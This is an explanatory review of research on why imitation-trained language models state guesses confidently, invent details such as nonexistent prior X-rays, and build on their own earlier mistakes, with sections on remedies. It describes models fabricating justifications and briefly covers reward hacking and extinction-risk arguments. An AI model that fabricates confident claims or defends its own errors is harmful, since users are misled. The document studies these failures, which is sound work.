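In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016, and explain why they think each one fails. Even if they are right, an imitator can still do harm short of extinction that its expert would have avoided. In the lamp example, the clone opens the bad box half the time, although the expert never does.

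## What do language models learn from writers who know more than they do?

People often know things they don't write down. In 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that a language model trained to copy such people guesses what they knew, then writes as confidently as they did.

In a made-up example, a phone company has two plans with different data limits, and half of its customers are on each. Support staff can see which plan a customer has, but the chat logs don't include it. When a customer asks about their limit, staff state the right one 95% of the time and ask which plan the customer has 5% of the time. A model that imitates these chats as closely as possible states each plan's limit 47.5% of the time and asks 5% of the time. It needs to ask every time because it can't see the plan, but it asks only as often as the staff who could.

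This is policy averaging again. Gao points out that it amounts to drawing the hidden fact at random from the model's own beliefs, then replying like someone who had seen it. The clone in effect chooses the plan at random, but its reply reads exactly like one from a person looking at the screen. Engineers could in theory put everything the staff knew into the model's input, but people leave a great deal unsaid, and the model gives no sign when the engineers forget something.

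The mismatch can also go the other way. If the model sees the screen but the staff it learned from didn't, it will ask customers which plan they have, even though the screen shows it. If those staff guessed instead of asking, the model will copy their guessing and give the wrong limit half the time. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and can make a model look less capable than it is. One model can have both problems in different subjects.

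Imitation can fail even when nothing is missing from the record. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator. A model that copies this person but is worse at arithmetic will use one just as rarely and get more sums wrong, while a model that is better at arithmetic will use one more often than it needs to. Recording more variables wouldn't help, because the person and the model differ in reasoning ability, not in information.

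### Comparing an X-ray with one the model never saw

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. Many programs that write radiology reports get only the new image, but they learn from reports by people who also saw the earlier ones.

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched a public collection of about 227,000 chest X-ray reports for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This figure overstates the share that mention earlier scans, because "change" can also describe things like wear in the spine. Programs trained on such reports call a heart "stable" without an earlier scan to compare it with.

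*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found false references to earlier reports in 43.0% of its model's outputs. The researchers then deleted every sentence with such a reference from the training reports and retrained the model. The false references fell by 99.8%, and a clinical accuracy score fell by 4.0%.

Other researchers tried to correct the model after training it, using preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), experts checked reports on 33 X-ray studies. The share of reports that mentioned an earlier exam fell from 45% to between 18% and 24%, depending on the settings. The share with a clinically significant error was 61% before and between 64% and 85% afterwards. With so few reports,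 the smaller differences may be due to chance.

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) reports that models trained without clinical context invented comparisons with earlier scans, even for patients who had none. It attributes these errors to the missing context.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Engineers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), which produces a *base model*. They then train it on example questions and answers (supervised fine-tuning), which is a form of behavioral cloning. If the answers contain facts that the base model never learned, fine-tuning may teach the model to state things it doesn't know.

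Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this conjecture, citing Gao as one of its sources, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, many factual questions 170 times each and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different proportions of unknown facts.

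The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and once it had learned them, it did worse on new questions. In a linear fit, learning a training set made up entirely of known facts raised test accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and learning one made up entirely of unknown facts lowered it by 8.3 points. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts and stopped at the best point, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model had reliably known. When they continued until it had memorised the whole set, it answered 55.8%.

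Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" helped. With half of the training facts unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The relabelled model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Relabelling therefore cut wrong answers from 57% to 22% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 43% to 36%.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model learns one "blind guess" for all the questions it can't answer. The guess is whatever answer fits the unfamiliar training questions best on average. This is policy averaging over questions that the model can't tell apart.

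They tested the idea on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. When the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions approached 50% B and 50% C. In a separate test with open-ended questions, one model learned to say "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, and another learned to say it equally often but for random questions. Only the first model said it more often as questions became less familiar.

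### Guessing or forgetting?

Another possible explanation for Gekhman and colleagues' result is that new facts damage old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by teaching a small model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes.

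After a million new facts, accuracy on facts the model had known before fell by 39 points when the new facts used realistic names, and by at most 4 points when they used codes. If the model were simply learning to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should do similar harm. With 10,000 facts, the harm grew steadily as the names became more similar to real ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar ones already stored. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

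They also found that the damage is largely avoidable. When they penalised the model for moving away from the predictions it had made early in fine-tuning, it still learned the new facts, and the loss on old ones fell from about 15 points to 2.

This is good evidence that Gao's argument doesn't explain *forgetting*. But Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, whereas Gao's argument is about questions it could never answer. The model might also learn to guess only on questions about coded places, which look unlike other questions.

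Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested guessing more directly. They split the answers in a fine-tuning set into single claims and asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five differently worded questions about each claim that required knowledge. A claim counted as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. A stronger model then rewrote each training answer without its unknown claims, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained.

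In one experiment, they changed only the share of known claims among those that required knowledge. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | True claims | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
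| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the first learned to refuse often. This fits Gao's argument, because only the first version's training answers stopped where the model's own knowledge stopped. The experiment used a single small model, and the number of claims per training answer also varied somewhat.

*PRISM* (2026) changes the training objective, but not the training answers, to control how much confidence the model gains on words that depend on factual knowledge.

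### Errors from statistics and scoring

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains false statements without referring to what writers saw. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a language model can learn them only if they appear in its training text. For such facts, the paper assumes that writers either give the right answer or say "I don't know".

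Let $s$ be the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only once in the whole training set. This share estimates how often the model will face a question whose answer it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

$$s-\delta-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. If 20% of a billion training examples are questions answered only once in the data, a calibrated model gives a false birthday at least 18.9% of the time.

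Kalai and colleagues use "calibrated" differently from Gao. For them, it means roughly that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Gao calls a model miscalibrated if it acts as though it knew more than it does. The phone company's clone is calibrated in the first sense, because its 47.5% for each plan is exactly right, but miscalibrated in Gao's sense, because every limit it states sounds certain.

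Kalai and colleagues' argument overlaps with Gao's in the case of birthdays. In their analysis, writers know every birthday they state, but a model that has never seen a particular birthday can only copy how often writers say "I don't know". If writers say it 10% of the time, the model names a date the other 90% of the time, and that date is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such questions there are.

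Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, which is 9 points at $t=0.9$. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model is right with a probability above $t$.

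### Which evidence separates the accounts?

The accounts differ on what would reduce errors. If rare facts cause the errors, training on each fact more often should help, but if the writer had information the model lacks, more text of the same kind shouldn't. The radiology case supports Gao's account, because "unchanged" is one of the most common words in the reports, and deleting the references to earlier scans removed almost all the errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors that depend on context outside the prompt.

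If models guess because of how their answers are scored, changing the scores should change their behaviour even when the questions stay the same. Kang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, where a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, but increasingly declined to answer them when that reply scored 0. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing persists because of scoring.

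Becker and colleagues' experiment also supports Gao's explanation, because the models' behaviour changed with the knowledge in the answers while the training method stayed the same. None of these results rules out the other causes. The effect of unknown facts on *known* ones is a separate matter, best explained by interference.

### Rewarding the model's own answers

Imitation rewards a model for writing what an informed person wrote, whether or not the model knows it. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a confident guess about something it doesn't know is usually wrong and loses points. In Kang and colleagues' second scoring scheme, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than 60% of the time. To get the highest score, the model has to base its confidence on what it knows, not on what the writer knew.

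Gao warns that this replaces one problem with another. A reward that captures everything we want is hard to write, so a model may find ways to score well without doing what its designers intended. The resulting errors can be more varied and less predictable than those of imitation. Engineers often limit them by penalising the model for moving away from its imitation-trained version, but the usual penalty discourages corrections to the model's confidence as much as any other change. Gao suggests looking for a penalty that falls lightly on such corrections and heavily on other changes.

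Kang and colleagues found a version of this problem in reward models, which predict how good an answer is. A reward model trained on another system's answers scored unfamiliar false claims too high. They therefore trained a reward model on answers from its own base model. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics, so the reward model learned to give low scores there. A language model trained with it wrote biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% with the ordinary reward model and 47% after fine-tuning alone. For film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

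Becker and colleagues asked the public model OLMo 3 7B for the same 500 biographies at three stages of its training. It refused 9 times after supervised fine-tuning, 200 times after preference optimisation and 229 times after reinforcement learning. True claims rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860, while false claims fell by more than half. Later training can therefore teach a model to decline without making it less informative overall, although the comparison doesn't show which part of that training had this effect.

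Rewriting the training answers had a larger downside. For Qwen 3 4B, it raised refusals from 4 to 252 and cut false claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but true claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. In one set of questions, half were unanswerable because they mentioned invented things. The model trained on rewritten answers refused 79% of these, compared with 51% for the ordinary model, but it also refused 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24%.

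### Plans that rely on imitating informed people

Even under a plan like Christiano's "copycat" AI, a machine can do things its user never would. For example, programs trained to copy radiologists can compare a patient's X-ray with an earlier one that doesn't exist. A radiologist might write such a sentence, but about a different patient. The program may then build on the false comparison in later sentences.

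Such a plan therefore has to deal with the difference between what the person and the AI know. Engineers can give the AI what the person knew, remove from the demonstrations whatever depends on knowledge the AI lacks, or reward the AI for asking or declining when it is unsure. The first two require someone to know what the AI is missing. That is easy when the missing information is an earlier X-ray, but Becker and colleagues expect it to be harder for answers that combine many facts, steps of reasoning and unstated assumptions. The third depends on the quality of the reward.

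Better imitation wouldn't solve the problem. Gao expects it to persist even in superhuman models, because the training objective doesn't reward a model for acting on its own uncertainty. Since the failure produces no warning, engineers would have to look for it in cases where they know the AI lacks the information. For example, if a patient has no earlier scans, the AI must have invented any comparison with one in its report.

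## Do language models build on their own earlier mistakes?

A radiology program that builds on its own invented comparison is an example of *snowballing*, in which a language model makes further false claims to fit an earlier mistake of its own. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured the effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4, the best-known chat models of the time. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who devised the backdoor test for imitators.)

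### Checking a claim in a new session

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Every question in a set has the same right answer:

- Is this number prime? The numbers were random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer is always yes.
- Can a traveller get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights? The answer is always no.
- Did any US senator represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The answer is always no.

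After a model gives a wrong answer, it has to support that answer with something easy to check, such as a factor, a flight or a senator's name.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave their answer in the first word more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.87% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked about this claim on its own in a new session, GPT-4 answered that 13 isn't a factor of 9677.

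| Questions | Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Of these, model rejected its own claim separately | Wrong answers when told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 339 | 125 (36.9%) | 2 |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 374 | 346 (92.5%) | 37 |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 396 (96.6%) | 139 |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 417 (94.3%) | 21 |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 98 (64.1%) | 0 |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 323 (74.3%) | 0 |

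Zhang and colleagues report that, averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 87%. (They list 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but 98 out of 153 is 64.1%, which would lower its average to 66%.)

These percentages may overstate what the models knew. A prime has no factors except 1 and itself, so a model that answered "no" to every checking question about factors would get a perfect score. "No" is also the sensible guess, since only one number in 13 is divisible by 13, for example. The flight questions are better evidence because the prompt lists the flights, so the model only has to read the list.

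Only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "not prime" is a good guess for a model that hasn't worked out the answer. The low accuracy therefore also doesn't mean the models were worse than useless at arithmetic.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question made the models reason before they answered. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. Most of the remaining errors still snowballed (55 of GPT-4's 58 and 123 of ChatGPT's 141). In one, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then planned a route using the flight that didn't exist.

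When the models reasoned before answering, snowballed errors fell from 72% to 4% of all 1,500 questions for GPT-4 and from 41% to 8% for ChatGPT. Reasoning first therefore prevented most of the snowballing by preventing the mistakes that start it. Making the models' word choice more random hardly changed the error rates.

### Why would a model defend a wrong answer?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the wrong first word to too little computation. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, but testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route takes a chain of steps that grows with the problem. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, the computation for one word isn't enough for large cases. But this can't explain the false factor that follows, because by then the model can use as many words as it needs to calculate. The theoretical argument also doesn't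 cover the senator questions, 87% of which GPT-4 got wrong.

One explanation for the false claims a model makes after a wrong answer is that training rewards text consistent with what came before. People who write "no" rarely go on to show that the answer is yes. In training, the earlier words also come from a person, so the model gets little practice at continuing from its own errors.

Self-delusion is another possible explanation. Someone who writes that a number isn't prime has usually checked, so a model that treats its own "no" as if such a person had written it would infer that a factor exists and name a plausible one. This could also explain why the model rejects the same factor when asked about it separately, since any particular candidate is unlikely to be a factor even when the number isn't prime and must have one.

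### The same mistake, attributed to someone else

Researchers can compare these explanations by keeping a mistake the same and changing who appears to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors in two places. In one condition, the error was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, it was in the user's message, and the model replied to it. The errors ranged from a wrong answer to 1 + 1 up to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the model's *blind spot* as

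$$1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 90% of the user's errors but only 30% of its own has a blind spot of 67%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Tsui also measured it in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

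Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the same model could correct the same error in the user's message. Lack of space to calculate can't explain it either, because the model could write the same amount in both conditions.

Chen, Su and colleagues ran a similar test on nine models in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026). They planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning and told the model to check its work. In some versions, they also repeated the wrong step word for word as a message from the user, a result from a calculator, or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly said that the step was wrong.

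When only told to check, Llama 3.3 70B never did this on ordering puzzles (such as working out who ranks above whom), but it did so 93.3% of the time when the same claim came from the user. Presenting the claim as the user's raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, although each combination had only 30 problems.

To test whether repetition helped just by drawing attention to the error, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 6.7 percentage points. They also tried different wrappers around the claim. Qwen2.5 72B identified the planted error in 16.7% of arithmetic problems with no wrapper, 33.3% when the repeated claim was in square brackets, and 70.0% when it appeared as a memory entry.

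These results favour the explanation based on training habits over self-delusion, but not decisively. If a model weighed each claim by how reliable its source usually is, it would trust a stored memory or a calculator more than a passing thought. But the models often rejected claims from memory most readily. Adding brackets also doubled the rejection rate, even though brackets give no information about who made a claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that instruction training teaches models to respond to text from others, so they have little practice at criticising a step in their own reasoning.

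Self-delusion does predict another of their results. On problems that Qwen2.5 72B had solved correctly, it adopted a planted false claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. When the researchers told the model to treat its memory as true without checking, the rate for claims planted in memory rose to 70%. Whether the model accepts a claim depends on the claim's apparent source, as it would for a model that reads text as evidence about its writer.

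The 83% is hard to reconcile with the result of the main test, where relabelling barely changed final accuracy because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. The two tests used different problems, which may explain the discrepancy.

In Tsui's best-known intervention, adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. This result fits either explanation. People usually write "wait" just before they find a mistake, so the word could prompt a habit of correction, or it could be evidence that the writer was wrong.

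Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two small models differed when an error was the user's rather than their own. Shifting the activity towards the user-error state made the models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted it in that direction, so at least two separate mechanisms seem to be involved.

### Reasoning models recover more often

Newer *reasoning models* learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, which means that they recovered better from errors in their own reply than from the user's. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error planted in their own reply:

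| Model without reasoning | Right answers | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning off | 11.7% | 86.8% | Same model, reasoning on | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 4.5% | 79.3% | Same model, reasoning on | 89.4% |

Chen and colleagues also ran a small check on DeepSeek-R1, which identified the planted error every time, no matter who seemed to have made it. Planted errors therefore have much less effect on reasoning models. But none of the tests covered here repeats the 2023 questions on a newer model, and the 2026 experiments mostly use models from 2024 and 2025.

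A planted error may also be easier to spot than a real one, because the model might never have written it. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui calls these rates a lower bound on the share of errors that models had the knowledge to catch. They are far below the 67% and 87% in the 2023 study, whose questions were designed so that a wrong answer would lead to a claim that is easy to check.

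### Conversations that go wrong early

Users often explain what they want a little at a time. Suppose someone asks how long it will take to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour, and the model answers three hours. The user then adds that two melt every 15 minutes, which leaves a net 12 an hour and makes the right answer five hours. A model that builds on its first answer may get this wrong.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 600 tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. They split each task into pieces, and a program acting as the user revealed at most one piece per message. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than when the models got the whole task at once.

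Models given all the pieces in a single list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the tasks wasn't the main cause of the drop. Reasoning didn't help much. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its single-message performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, compared with 62% for GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model.

Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed the missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. They also found that models gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation, so the 39% isn't a measure of snowballing alone. A further test on four of the tasks comes closer to isolating it. The table gives average scores out of 100:

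| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece per message | One piece per message, then everything restated at the end | Everything so far restated in each message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the user restated everything in the last message of a conversation than when it got the same pieces with no conversation before them. The likely reason is the earlier conversation, which included the model's own failed attempts.

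*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tests this by deleting the model's past replies from the conversation and keeping the user's messages. Models did worse on school mathematics problems when their replies stayed in. When deletion led to a right answer, the full conversation often contained a detail that the model had invented and then reused for several turns.

A model's accuracy can decline over a conversation for reasons other than its own earlier mistakes. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents to answer questions, some systems lost much of their accuracy when the question was merely reworded as a series of clues. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, even the strongest model tested, GPT-5, fell from an average score of 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 two questions later. However, follow-up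 questions may be harder.

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models as a user added requirements to a program over eight turns. Depending on the model, code that had worked earlier broke in 40% to 73% of tasks, and later turns rarely fixed it. The first version could be correct, and later changes, such as adding error handling, introduced the faults. This resembles snowballing only in that the faults usually persisted.

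In *MedBench v5* (2026), when researchers withheld or delayed medical evidence, clinical models were more likely to carry unsupported claims into later turns and use them in a diagnosis. They didn't make many more of these claims at the start.

### Long answers, pictures and agents

A model can also build on a mistake within one long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, split answers from open models into separate claims and checked each one. In the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one. At 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely, with a false claim following a true one about 29% of the time and a false one about 50% of the time.

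Difficult topics could cause this pattern, since a model that knows little about a person will get several facts wrong in a row. Chakrabarti therefore counted only answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. This makes topic difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because one answer can cover both familiar and obscure parts of a person's life.

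Chakrabarti's figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable: bigger models deteriorate more over the course of an answer. On one benchmark, the smallest model's error rate rose from 63% at the start of an answer to 72% at the end, while the rate for the largest, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 11% to 28%. The largest model's final error rate was still lower than the smallest model's initial one.

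Chakrabarti tested for a causal effect by using a stronger model to adjust word choice after the first false claim. This removed 35% to 74% of the later false claims. Part of the reduction may come from the stronger model's knowledge, although Chakrabarti tried to prevent this by keeping the average disagreement between the two models constant.

The evidence from images is weaker. *Mementos* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well nine models describe sequences of images, such as video frames. GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA-1.5 did worse on sequences with more events, which the researchers attribute partly to snowballing. But the decline was in *recall*, the share of real objects and actions that a description mentions, so it shows that the models left out a larger share, not that they invented more.

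In one of their examples, a model mistook a scene for a tennis court and then described a person holding a racket, which does look like snowballing. But across models and types of picture, the correlation between errors about objects and errors about actions was usually weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4.

*MM-Snowball* (2026) tests models in conversations about a picture. In the third message, the user asks about an object that isn't in the picture, and the next two messages build on that error. Models tended to follow the conversation instead of the picture. Since the user introduced the error, the models could be deferring to the user as much as failing to correct themselves.

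An *agent*, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, could in principle build on a mistake for hours. Chen and colleagues tested models in an agent format, but they planted one error in a short problem and let the model continue for only a few turns. The programming conversations lasted eight turns. *PHRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning after a hallucination, cites work that follows false claims through chains of agents and whole research projects.

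An agent's errors could accumulate over a long run, but it also gets feedback that a model answering a question doesn't. A programming agent, for example, can run its code and see whether it fails. As with the slot machines, recovery should depend on how reliable the feedback is, so an agent should recover more easily from a bug that a test exposes than from a mistaken assumption about what its user wants.

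### Remedies and their limits

Reasoning before answering gives the model more steps for the calculation, and it doesn't have to justify an answer it has already given. This worked well on the 2023 questions, which the model could answer by reasoning. It helps less with facts, because a model that never learned a fact can't work it out by thinking longer.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Asked when someone received an honour, the model first suggested "maybe" 2005. It then invented support for that year and became more confident. With longer reasoning, wrong answers appeared earlier in the chain of thought and came up more often. The model had committed to a guess in its private reasoning before it answered the user.

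When a model checks a claim in a fresh context, the claim no longer has to fit the earlier text. Zhang and colleagues used this method to get the models to reject their own factors and flights. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes doing this routinely, with one session producing a piece of work and another reviewing it. The researchers expect the reviewing session to treat the work as someone else's and so avoid the blind spot, but they didn't measure it directly.

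Reviewing its own work can only help a model if it notices the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. A Claude model detected 10% of its errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 detected 82%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make deeper mistakes, which are harder to find.

Some detectors estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and comparing the meanings of its answers. Chakrabarti found that one such measure was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The model's answers varied less in meaning after a mistake, so this kind of detector is weakest when mistakes snowball.

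Feedback from a person can help models correct errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in responses and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 81.7% without feedback and 90.9% with user feedback. Feedback can also mislead models. When *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) told models that a correct puzzle solution was wrong, they usually agreed.

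Prompts that tell a model to doubt itself, including "Wait", carry the same risk of making it abandon a right answer. Tsui's benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would do this. Telling a model to distrust its reasoning in general doesn't always help it find errors. Chen and colleagues tried three such instructions on Qwen2.5 72B, and the model identified the planted error in 3.3%, 0% and 23.3% of problems, compared with 16.7% with the ordinary instruction to check. Presenting the step with the error as a memory worked much better, but someone first had to know which step that was.

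Training on examples that contain corrections directly addresses the habit of building on earlier mistakes. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the data used to fine-tune models. The typical answer contained none in five widely used datasets, but in two datasets written by reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of these examples were about mathematics, but the model got better at correcting mathematical errors. This suggests that it learned to correct itself in general, rather than learning more mathematics. On school mathematics problems, however, it still corrected only 36.3% of the errors in its own reply, compared with 55.6% of those in the user's message.

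Reinforcement learning should help for a more basic reason, which is that the model practises on its own attempts, mistakes included. It can then learn that its first guess is poor evidence of the right answer and that going back to correct it can improve the result. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning that turns language models into assistants may work partly by reducing self-delusion, but they tested this only in simple games.

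The recovery of reasoning models is the best evidence for this in language, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because reasoning models also write longer answers and some learned from another model's corrections instead of their own attempts. Qwen3 was trained with reinforcement learning, but with reasoning switched off, its 32-billion-parameter version recovered from only 4.5% of planted errors. The self-correction it learned in one mode did not carry over to the other.

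Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning reduces false claims overall, which matters here because a model that makes more false claims has more mistakes to build on. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that combining fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either method alone tends to increase it.
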